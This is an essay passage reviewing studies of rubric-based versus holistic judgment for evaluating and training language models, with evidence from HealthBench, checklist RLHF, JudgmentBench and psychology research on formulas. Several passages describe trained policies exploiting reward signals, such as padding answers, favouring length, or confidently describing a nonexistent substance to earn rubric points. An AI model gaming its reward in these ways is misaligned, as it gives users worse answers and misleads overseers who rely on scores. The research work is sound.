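| **Overall score, no rubric** | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| **Rubric** | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. A reference answer helped almost as much as a rubric, which suggests that rubrics help partly by telling the judge what a good answer contains. In the no-rubric version, the judge compared each output directly with the reference, while in the rubric version another model used the reference to write the criteria. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as training on the model-written ones.

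Other results in the study fit Dawes's findings about weights. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The choice of criteria mattered more than how Gunjal and colleagues weighted them. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response was concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

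These gains should be discounted somewhat because HealthBench itself scores answers against rubrics. A model trained to satisfy criteria should do well on such a test, even if a physician reading the whole answer would see less improvement. Gunjal and colleagues also tested science training on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The rubric-trained model beat the one trained on overall scores by about 7% in relative terms. This gain is smaller, but it comes from a test that doesn't score answers against rubrics. None of the baselines used human preferences.

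In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues made a comparison closer to ordinary RLHF. They took 130,000 real chatbot requests and had small models answer each one. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways those answers could fail. Each item on the resulting checklist was a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100.

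The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers per request. The larger model scored each answer on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a word appeared, they averaged in the program's result too. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item and used direct preference optimization to train the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer. For the baselines, either a reward model chose the better answer or the same 72B judge scored the answers without a checklist.

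| Test | Before training | Skywork reward model | Judge alone | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows specific constraints in a request, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's. Only checklist training improved all five scores. The title of Viswanathan and colleagues' paper still overstates the result, because the Skywork reward model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Correcting for answer length removes about half of its AlpacaEval lead. Each method did best on the tests most like its training signal, which was a list of requirements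 for checklist training and human preferences for the reward model.

The comparison with the unaided judge is the stronger evidence for written criteria, since the same model did the scoring both times. It did better with the checklist on all five tests. In one example, where the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the unaided judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist that included whether the translation was accurate and complete, the same judge gave them about 95 and 0.

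However, model judges may not share the human weakness that Dawes identified. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested several ways of using rubrics on essays, biology questions and attempts to make models misbehave. The judge agreed most closely with expert graders when it received the whole rubric at once and gave a single grade. Scoring each criterion separately consistently did worse. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best overall results with a single score based on the full rubric. Language models seem to benefit from written criteria without needing to add up separate scores, so the psychologists' evidence for formulas supports only part of how developers use rubrics today.

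Rubrics can help even where answers can be checked. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize the bad steps.

### Reading the rubric before training

Supporters of rubrics also argue that people can inspect them. A reward model stores what it learned from raters in billions of numbers, and nobody can search them for the place where it gives too little weight to bleeding. A pharmacist can read the five lines of the faulty ibuprofen rubric and object to the 2 points for "states nothing false", and the developer can change those points before training a model with the rubric.

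Readers can find mistakes in published rubrics by checking the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues reprint a model-written rubric for a chemistry question about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is apparently a garbled version of "emulsifiers", but the rubric gives 4 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A policy trained on it would earn reward for confidently describing a substance that doesn't exist. PRBench forbids criteria that bundle several requirements together, yet one of its sample criteria, worth 10 points, requires four separate steps in a bank's response to a cash shortage, so an answer with only three of them gets no points for that criterion.

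Finding such mistakes takes time. Gunjal and colleagues' science set has about 20,600 rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria each, or roughly 155,000 criteria, and nobody is likely to read them all. Experts reviewed every criterion in PRBench and disputed 6.1% of them, or about one per task. A developer who generates thousands of rubrics without reading any loses most of this advantage.

Rubrics are also useful after scoring, because they show which criteria a low-scoring response failed. Akyürek and colleagues grouped their criteria by the skill each required. GPT-5 met 64% of the criteria in a group about international corporate tax law, and Grok-4 met 16%. A developer can use that result to decide what training material to buy, but couldn't do so knowing only that lawyers preferred GPT-5.

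Explicit rubrics can also show developers which of a judge's scores to distrust. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade research reports. The models disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Their software also makes the judge give a reason for every verdict, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that models produce these reasons after the fact and that they can't replace human review. The criteria and verdicts are a dependable record of how the score was reached, but the judge's explanations may not be.

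A record also matters to the people a decision hurts. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a point system to divide cuts in student fellowships among departments, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realized that it could not ethically or politically cut people's funding on intuition.

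### The author's values and blind spots

A written rubric is still one author's opinion, and training applies that opinion to every answer the model writes. The ibuprofen rubric gives 2 points for advising the user to see a doctor. Someone who can't afford a doctor may find that advice useless, but a model trained on the rubric will learn to give it to everyone. If forty contractors had compared answers overall instead, at least some might have preferred one that helped the person directly.

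Defenders of explicit rubrics can say that overall verdicts contain values too, but that nobody can point to them. A critic can quote and dispute a rule that DeepMind wrote for its Sparrow chatbot, but would have to infer from thousands of choices that a pool of contractors undervalues poor patients. I suspect the defenders are right about values, which people usually notice once they are written down.

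Blind spots in a rubric are harder to catch, because a reader can't easily object to a missing criterion. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria listing pitfalls to avoid, their model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models writing rubrics have trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter, because doing so takes human intuition and expertise. The false claim about a full meal is an example of such a mistake.

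Looking at outputs before writing the criteria helps. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists based on sample answers with checklists based on the request alone. Policies trained on the sample-based checklists satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of FollowBench cases, compared with 72.8% for the others. The evidence that the sample-based checklists covered more is mixed. The researchers' own check of 50 requests found them more comprehensive, but GPT-4o, rating a larger set, found them less comprehensive. Sample answers also show only the faults of today's models, and training changes which faults a model has.

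The protection a written rubric offers also depends on who can read it. Akyürek and colleagues published their criteria, but the rubrics for BigLaw Bench, a legal test from the company Harvey, are private, so lawyers outside the company can't read the criteria and object to them.

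## The case for combining the two

The psychologists' evidence for formulas counts against the way experts combine information, but not against their ability to notice what matters. Dawes illustrated this ability with chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at.

Someone who accepts this can combine the pharmacist's judgment with a rubric. The pharmacist can rate separate qualities of an answer, and a formula can add up the ratings. Or the pharmacist can choose between whole answers, and a developer can work out criteria from those choices. A developer can also derive criteria from the published work of good professionals.

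### Experts rate the parts

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn ran the Hodgkin's disease study in 1972 and called the approach "expert measurement and mechanical combination". Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the pathologists rated each biopsy on nine dimensions they considered relevant. Formulas built from these ratings were only modestly accurate, but they were more accurate than the pathologists' overall ratings.

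The inputs in Einhorn's study were themselves judgments, because a person has to interpret a biopsy. His study is therefore closer to rating AI outputs than the studies that relied on grades and test scores are.

The experts must be able to judge the parts. In Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prisoners up for parole on qualities such as the risk of future crime. A year later, none of these ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with the parolees' behavior, while a formula using the type of offense, past convictions and prison rule violations had a correlation of 0.22. Unlike the pathologists, who described what they saw, the interviewers were making forecasts. By the same logic, a pharmacist can probably score more accurately whether an answer mentions bleeding than whether it will keep the patient safe.

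An overall verdict can still help if it comes last. In 1956, Kahneman found that Israeli army interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted later performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and a simple average of the scores did better. An intuitive rating made after the trait scores was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) reports a similar result from a large database of structured interviews. A formula applied to the interviewers' ratings was more accurate than their overall judgment, and combining the two was the most accurate.

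Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In the few settings where researchers showed people a formula's output and let them try to improve on it, the people did worse than the formula. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed which players had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award, knowing that a simple rule about team standings was right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. The results may differ because the baseball experts could discard the rule's answer, whereas combining an expert's verdict with a formula at a fixed weight limits the damage a bad verdict can do.

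In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted the army's procedure for business as the mediating assessments protocol. A board considering a takeover first chooses a handful of questions, such as how much revenue the merger would add. It rates the evidence on each question separately, without considering how much that question matters, and starts with any that could decide the matter alone. Members hold back general remarks about the deal until they can see all the ratings, then discuss it as a whole and vote. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against numerical weights because executives reject them and because such weights don't allow for interactions between criteria.

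This would suit the ibuprofen case. Safety would be a pass-or-fail requirement, so answer A would fail before anyone counted its good advice. But the protocol leaves the final step to intuition, and the pathologists got that step wrong. It does this partly because people dislike formulas. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, note that practitioners seldom use formulas to choose employees and students, despite the evidence in their favor. This is less of a problem for a developer who pays raters, because the developer can compute the sum without persuading a board. The protocol itself also has little evidence behind it. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's main example is a venture capital firm whose members liked it, and they expected that measuring its effects would take years.

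The protocol also has raters apply the criteria before giving a verdict, the reverse of the order Sadler recommended. Students in Wilson and Schooler's study chose worse courses after rating every attribute of each one. The army's interviewers, by contrast, scored six traits that Kahneman had picked as relevant, which may be why rating the parts didn't hurt their judgment. A developer could easily test which order works better for AI outputs by randomly assigning raters to one or the other and counting how many planted errors each group caught.

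### Criteria drawn from choices

A rater who can't say how much a criterion matters reveals something about it by choosing. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a way to recover weights from such choices. Answer A does better than answer B on advising a doctor and asking about the dose, and B does better on stating nothing false. If the pharmacist picks B, a weighted sum can agree only if

w_false > w_doctor + w_dose.

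Every further choice adds an inequality and may narrow the range of possible weights. Sometimes no weights fit. If A's line about the meal were replaced with a wrong date for the invention of ibuprofen, the pharmacist would probably prefer A, which requires w_false < w_doctor + w_dose. The contradiction shows that "states nothing false" covers errors that the pharmacist treats very differently, so somebody has to split that criterion. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* applies the procedure to 80 raters, with up to eight choices from each. The procedure can detect such contradictions, but the recovered weights still need a separate check for errors.

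Comparisons can supply the criteria as well as the weights. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with rubrics that people had written for about 3,400 prompts and added criteria while a model was training. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt, and an earlier version of it wrote eight more. Another model, o3-mini, compared the answers in pairs, listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into weighted criteria. It then merged duplicates, which left about eight new criteria to add to the rubric before the model trained on it.

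One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky, and two answers say so. One of them adds that the chalky substance dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks, although anyone who compares them can see that the one with the extra detail is padded.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal reason for adding criteria. Assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. The training step computed from the rubric then differs from the ideal one by at most

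c × (sum of the sizes of the missing weights),

where c depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Each missing criterion that somebody finds lowers this limit. The argument says nothing about added criteria that are wrong, however, and Sadler would reject its starting assumption.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on science and mathematics prompts, which gave the first two columns of results below, and on general requests, which gave the rest:

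| Training signal | Held-out expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 34.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Model judge's overall score | 36.7 | 34.5 | 51.0 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
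| The same, plus criteria from pairs | 41.5 | 38.1 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Criteria from pairs of answers did best on all five measures, but the gains are smaller than they look. The 8.6-point gain over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, so much of it probably came from longer answers. The comparison with criteria from single answers also isn't quite fair, because o3-mini received only answers from the starting model and could not base criteria on habits that the policy picked up in training.

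All of these comparisons were made by o3-mini rather than by people, and its task was to find differences between answers, not to choose the better one. The experiment suggests that comparing two answers is a good way to find criteria, but it can't show that those criteria capture what human experts prefer.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from human choices to develop rubrics for long research reports, which have no answer key. Models wrote two reports on each question, and at least three experts chose the one they preferred overall. The experts came from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree. A majority vote decided each of the 5,651 pairs.

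Lv and colleagues then trained a model to write rubrics. For each question, it produced a weighted list of criteria, and a judge model scored both reports on each criterion from 1 to 10. The rubric-writing model received a reward of +1 if the experts' preferred report got the higher weighted average and −1 if it didn't. The reward also depended on formatting and another model's assessment of the rubric. The experts' choices therefore shaped the kinds of criteria the model learned to write, even though the experts wrote none themselves.

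Rubrics from the best version matched the experts' preference on 65.7% of held-out pairs, up from 58.5% before training. GPT-5's rubrics matched it on 60.8%, and GPT-5 choosing without a rubric matched it on 59.9%. A general rubric written by people matched it on 48.8%, no better than chance. The test had only about 570 pairs, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the gain from training is larger.

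Two experts judging the same pair of reports agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of about 0.43. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these choices, and conclude that their rubrics come close to it. The true ceiling could be much higher, because the majority view of three experts is more reliable than one expert's view. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, no predictor could beat 71.4%. If all the pairs were equally hard, each expert would pick the generally preferred report about 83% of the time, and a perfect predictor would match the majority about 92% of the time. The learned rubrics may therefore miss much of what the experts agreed on.

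The learned rubrics were still useful for training. Lv and colleagues used several kinds of rubric to train the same research system and tested it on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. The system scored 41.8 before training, 42.9 after training on general rubrics, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned ones. Model judges gave these scores. Lv and colleagues also removed reports with evident factual errors before the experts saw them, so the experts never had to choose between a dull, accurate report and an impressive one with obvious mistakes. Their choices therefore provided little information about how heavily the rubrics should penalize such mistakes.

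### Criteria drawn from expert work

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) built rubrics without asking anyone for a preference. They took academic papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write the missing section at about the original length. They counted the published version as the better one.

Without a rubric, judges preferred the model's section to the human author's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges. Rubrics did even worse. When GPT-5.6 designed the instructions for writing a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time. Rubrics written without further guidance tended to be checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model could satisfy them by summarizing the whole paper in its conclusion,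 while the human author lost points for details left out on purpose.

This is a failure only if the originals are better, which Li and colleagues largely assumed. One later check supports that assumption. Under the rubrics they eventually learned, human authors led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on papers judged to be well written, but by only 0.37 on poorly written ones. If the rubrics had merely picked up on human quirks, the lead should have been about the same for both groups of papers.

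To get those rubrics, Li and colleagues optimized a single set of instructions for writing a rubric for any section. In each round, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 used the instructions to write rubrics, wrote its own version of each section, and scored both its version and the human one. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, received the cases that had gone wrong and how far the human versions scored above or below Muse Spark's. It then rewrote the instructions to widen the humans' lead. It had to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and keep the instructions within a maximum length. The researchers used eight papers for this process and five others to check the results. Over seven rounds, the humans' average score on those five rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and Muse Spark's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics favored economy, selection, and sections that served their own purpose instead of summarizing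 the whole paper.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 missing sections with these rubrics as the reward. They learned a second set of rubrics aimed at the faults that remained, and trained again. On a third set of rubrics held out of training, the model's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale where the human authors score 10. The second round mattered because, after the first, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human authors, but its score on the second set had dropped from 10.4 to 7.0.

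The method worked unevenly on other tasks. After one round, scores for continuing a story rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every other model tested. Scores for writing Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9, possibly because the judge used in training was too weak to recognize good articles.

Only 38 human comparisons support these gains. In blind tests, the researchers preferred the trained model's section to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 cases, all from their own papers, and its story continuation in 19 of 20. These results are unlikely to be luck, but the judges had developed the method themselves, and they didn't compare the trained model's writing with the human originals. The tests are therefore good evidence that training improved the model, but much weaker evidence that it writes papers almost as well as their authors.

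### Inherited bias and lost judgment

A rubric learned from raters' choices can inherit their biases. If pharmacists tend to pick the longer of two answers, a model rewarded for writing rubrics that predict their choices may learn to ask whether an answer is "comprehensive", and a policy trained on that criterion will pad its answers. Learning from published work has a similar problem, because papers reflect the habits of their field. An optimizer that looks for any difference between human and model writing may pick one of those habits rather than something that makes the writing better.

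A learned criterion is written down, so a pharmacist can strike out "comprehensive". Li and colleagues' method also leaves less to read, because one short set of instructions shapes every rubric. But a biased criterion rarely looks biased. Completeness is a virtue in a medical answer, and the wording doesn't show whether a judge will use the criterion to reward padding. Having the judge score pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths would show whether it does.

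Turning choices into criteria also loses whatever nobody manages to put into words. Spangher and colleagues try to measure this loss as the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that a trained model can predict but written criteria cannot. In a small example, Li and colleagues' rubrics for stories missed sentence length, a quality that was easy to state once somebody had noticed it. After training, the model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the authors' own continuations, yet it still scored 8.2 on the rubrics. When they added a reward from a short program that compared features such as sentence length with the original, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed the same.

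Supporters of formulas reply that the part of a judgment a formula leaves out may be worthless. Dawes and colleagues describe research that splits experts' judgments into a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a consistent remainder that presumably reflects intuition, and random inconsistency. Only the weighted-sum part was related to later outcomes.

That finding comes from judgments based on facts that somebody had already coded. A pharmacist reading answer A may notice something that no criterion mentions, such as the line about the meal. Most of the exceptions that Dawes and colleagues list are medical studies of this kind, in which doctors who had examined the patients in person predicted better than a formula. In such cases it makes sense to collect an overall verdict alongside the rubric score, give it a fixed weight, and look for a missing criterion whenever the two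 disagree. Formulas can improve this way. The intensive-care scoring system APACHE-II predicted worse than a specialist who had seen the patients, but its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did.

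## Do raters agree more with a rubric, and are they more accurate?

In schools, rubrics seem to raise agreement among raters. In the one direct test of accuracy with experts and AI outputs, comparing whole outputs did much better than using rubrics, though much of the difference may come from the length of the outputs. People who favor rubrics expect more agreement because raters who share a list of criteria look for the same things. They also expect better ratings, since experts in the studies Dawes described noticed the right features but combined them badly. People who favor holistic judgment expect comparisons of whole outputs to be the most dependable, and they suspect that raters who agree when using a rubric have often missed the same thing.

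### Marking in schools and universities

Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies from education and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they score separate criteria, fit the assignment, and come with marked examples or training. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes marks valid. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, found that university markers with a rubric tend to interpret students' work similarly, and they asked researchers to pay more attention to validity.

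Examples and training would also help raters who give a single overall grade, so written criteria can't account for all of the improvement. The best format also depends on the purpose. HEQCO (2020), Ontario's quality council for higher education, draws on Jonsson and Svingby in its advice on rubrics. It considers separate criteria often more accurate for identifying one student's strengths and needs, and overall judgments easier and cheaper for assessing a large population. Similarly, an AI developer may want to know what is wrong with one answer or which of two models is better.

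*Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018), a Swedish study, compared teachers who assessed parts of students' work separately with teachers who graded it as a whole. Those who scored separately agreed on 66% of grades (kappa 0.60), compared with 46% (kappa 0.41) for the holistic graders. But the correlation between teachers' rankings of the students was similar in the two groups, at 0.97 and 0.94. Separate scoring mainly reduced disagreement about what grade the work deserved, because the holistic graders already mostly agreed on who had done better. In RLHF only the order matters, so a developer who used comparisons would lose very little by leaving out the separate scores.

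Criteria help less when the work is complex. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* (2024) is an interview study with ten examiners of undergraduate theses. It starts from the widely accepted finding that common criteria don't produce consistent grades. Each examiner interprets the rubric in their own way and has their own idea of a good thesis.

### Grades first, criteria afterwards

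Markers may also decide on a grade before they look at the criteria. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while grading two assignments each. Almost all arrived at an overall grade, and none added up marks for separate elements. Four had no written criteria to hand, and two more had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. The others mostly used the criteria to check, refine or justify a grade they already had in mind. One lecturer went through structure, clarity and referencing, then concluded that "it's a high C so I'll give it 58".

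Bloxham and colleagues suggest that this may be the only way people can use criteria in a complex decision, and they didn't think it was cynical. Sadler recommended something similar. They also cite an Australian study in which markers made an overall judgment first, then gave each criterion a mark to match. Their own sample was small, and talking while marking may change how people mark.

Psychologists call the underlying tendency the halo effect. A rater's general impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character were more strongly correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. If a pharmacist dislikes answer A on ibuprofen because of the line about the meal, they may rate its explanation of the bleeding risk 2 out of 5, even though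 the explanation is as good as B's. The five rubric scores are then closer to one judgment recorded five times, and anyone who uses them to find out what the model did wrong will work on its explanation of bleeding even though it was fine.

Raters probably have less room to work backwards from an overall verdict with yes/no criteria than with a five-point scale, since it's hard to deny that an answer names a risk when it does. If raters do work backwards, their rubric scores should rank outputs in about the same order as their overall verdicts, but lawyers' scores did not.

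### Fifty-one lawyers and two methods

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, along with the rubrics that legal experts wrote for them. One task is to prepare questions for a first interview with a defendant, and another is to explain when a warrant expires. Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three levels. Its instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so the results didn't depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

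The 51 practicing lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one draft at each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between methods from task to task, so each was assigned both but never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
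|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which the higher-level draft won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order. Swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5, and random orders average 0. The rubrics were therefore close to useless for recovering the order, even though experts wrote them and other experts reviewed them.

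The gap looks much smaller in the second row because that row covers single judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling the judgments of mediocre judges can give accurate results, but only if the judges are right more often than wrong. Pooling more rubric scores only brings the result closer to whatever the rubric rewards.

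Some of the weakness came from criteria that didn't distinguish between drafts. Yang and colleagues compared drafts of different levels one criterion at a time, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level draft got more points more often than the lower-level one did. The totals varied widely, so the weakness didn't come from every draft scoring near the maximum. Removing the deductions for faults hardly changed the lawyers' results.

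All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also picked the higher-level draft more often when they compared drafts than when they scored them. Deductions partly explain this for GPT-5.4, which gave better drafts more points but also took more points off.

### How much of the advantage was length

The higher-level draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The lawyers didn't choose by length alone, since they picked the higher-level draft only 66.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues then had a model rewrite the lower-level draft in 300 pairs to be longer than the excellent one, and brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge those pairs again. The excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

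To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent draft exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%.

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3 points above chance. With length balanced, the excellent draft would win 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. These two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up left out pairs of good and intermediate drafts and because longer drafts may also have met more rubric criteria. The 66% is a rough estimate, since the share that remains after removing length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

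An effect of length isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and the rewritten drafts may have contained more useful analysis than the originals. But the timing suggests that some lawyers skimmed. The median difference in length between two drafts was nearly 600 words, which would take two and a half minutes to read at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute, yet the median comparison took less than two minutes. Each draft appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so lawyers had already seen some of the text by the later ones, but many still can't have read both drafts closely. Rubric scoring took longer partly because the lawyers had to look for specific things.

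The three quality levels are also a weakness, because one instruction moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas real work is often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. A model told to be excellent may also adopt a recognizable style, which a lawyer comparing whole drafts could notice without following the legal reasoning. The rubrics all came from one company, and better-designed ones might have produced better results.

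The design also can't show why comparisons did better, because the two methods differed in both the criteria and the number of drafts a lawyer saw at once. To separate these effects, some lawyers would have had to give each draft one overall score, or compare drafts one criterion at a time. The most senior lawyers gained least from comparisons. If comparisons did better because they drew on lawyers' tacit knowledge, senior lawyers should have gained most, since they have the most of it. The pattern fits Thurstone's explanation, that comparing is easier, better than it fits Polanyi's, but it is only suggestive because individual lawyers varied so much.

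### Agreement on AI outputs

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the judgment holistic and varied only the number of outputs judged at once, one of the two factors that *JudgmentBench* couldn't separate. Thirty-three graduate students rated chatbot replies one at a time from 1 to 5, and on another occasion chose between the same replies in pairs. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs.

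The students didn't agree more when they compared replies than when they rated each one separately. Weighted kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones, was 0.48 for the single ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, which included how much better the preferred reply was. When Dsouza and Kovatchev turned the single ratings into preferences by checking which reply had the higher score, agreement on the preferred reply was 0.38, against 0.40 for direct choices. The instructions were deliberately vague about what quality meant, which may have limited agreement under both methods.

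The format did change individual verdicts. A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing directly (59%). Chance agreement was below 50% because students could also say that neither reply was better. Most pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format didn't in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure related but different things.

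Comparing rubrics with holistic judgment across studies is harder because the studies used different raters, different work and different statistics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) adds figures for six datasets in which people rated dialogues, essays and long answers on separate qualities, mostly on scales with several levels.

| Work rated | Raters | Method | Agreement |
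|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Graduate students | Overall score, 1–5 | Weighted kappa 0.48 |
| The same replies | The same students | Choice of A, B or neither | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
| InstructGPT outputs (Ouyang and colleagues) | Trained contractors | Overall ranking | 72.6% |
| Professional deliverables (Patwardhan and colleagues) | People in the same occupation | Overall ranking | 71%, ties counted as half |
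| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | Experts with at least a master's degree | Choice of A or B | 71.4%; kappa about 0.43 |
| Legal drafts (Yang and colleagues) | Lawyers | Choice of A or B | 66.2%, each lawyer against the majority of the others |
| Legal drafts (Yang and colleagues) | Lawyers | Rubric | Reliability 0.442 |
| Legal and financial answers (Akyürek and colleagues) | Two experts | One yes/no criterion at a time | Kappa 0.59 |
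| Dialogues, essays and long answers (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Various | One quality at a time, mostly on several levels | Weighted kappa 0.29–0.52, each rater against the average of the others |

Raters choosing between whole outputs typically agree about 70% of the time, or a kappa near 0.4. Written criteria produce both the highest and the lowest kappas. Akyürek and colleagues' criteria were meant to be objective. In the dialogue datasets, raters judge qualities such as whether a reply is interesting, and they agree on those no better than raters do on whole outputs. Agreement seems to depend more on what the criteria cover than on whether raters have any.

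Even the 0.59 figure applies only to single criteria, and a developer needs a score for the whole answer. Suppose two raters use a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria and have an 80% chance of agreeing on each one. If their disagreements are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they will give an answer exactly the same total only 29% of the time, although their totals will usually be close.

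Small changes to how a judge receives a rubric can matter more than the choice between a rubric and an overall score. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, studied this with two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Three experts had given outputs both an overall score and yes/no answers about each part of the instruction. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of outputs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.536 with the experts', which means they ordered about 77% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Tau was 0.464 when the model answered each yes/no question in a separate request, and 0.167, or about 58% of pairs, when it answered all of them in one request.

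The model had leaned heavily toward "yes" when it answered the questions together, which resembles the halo effect in people. Dev and colleagues got their best agreement by giving a judge the whole rubric at once, but they asked it for one grade instead of separate answers.

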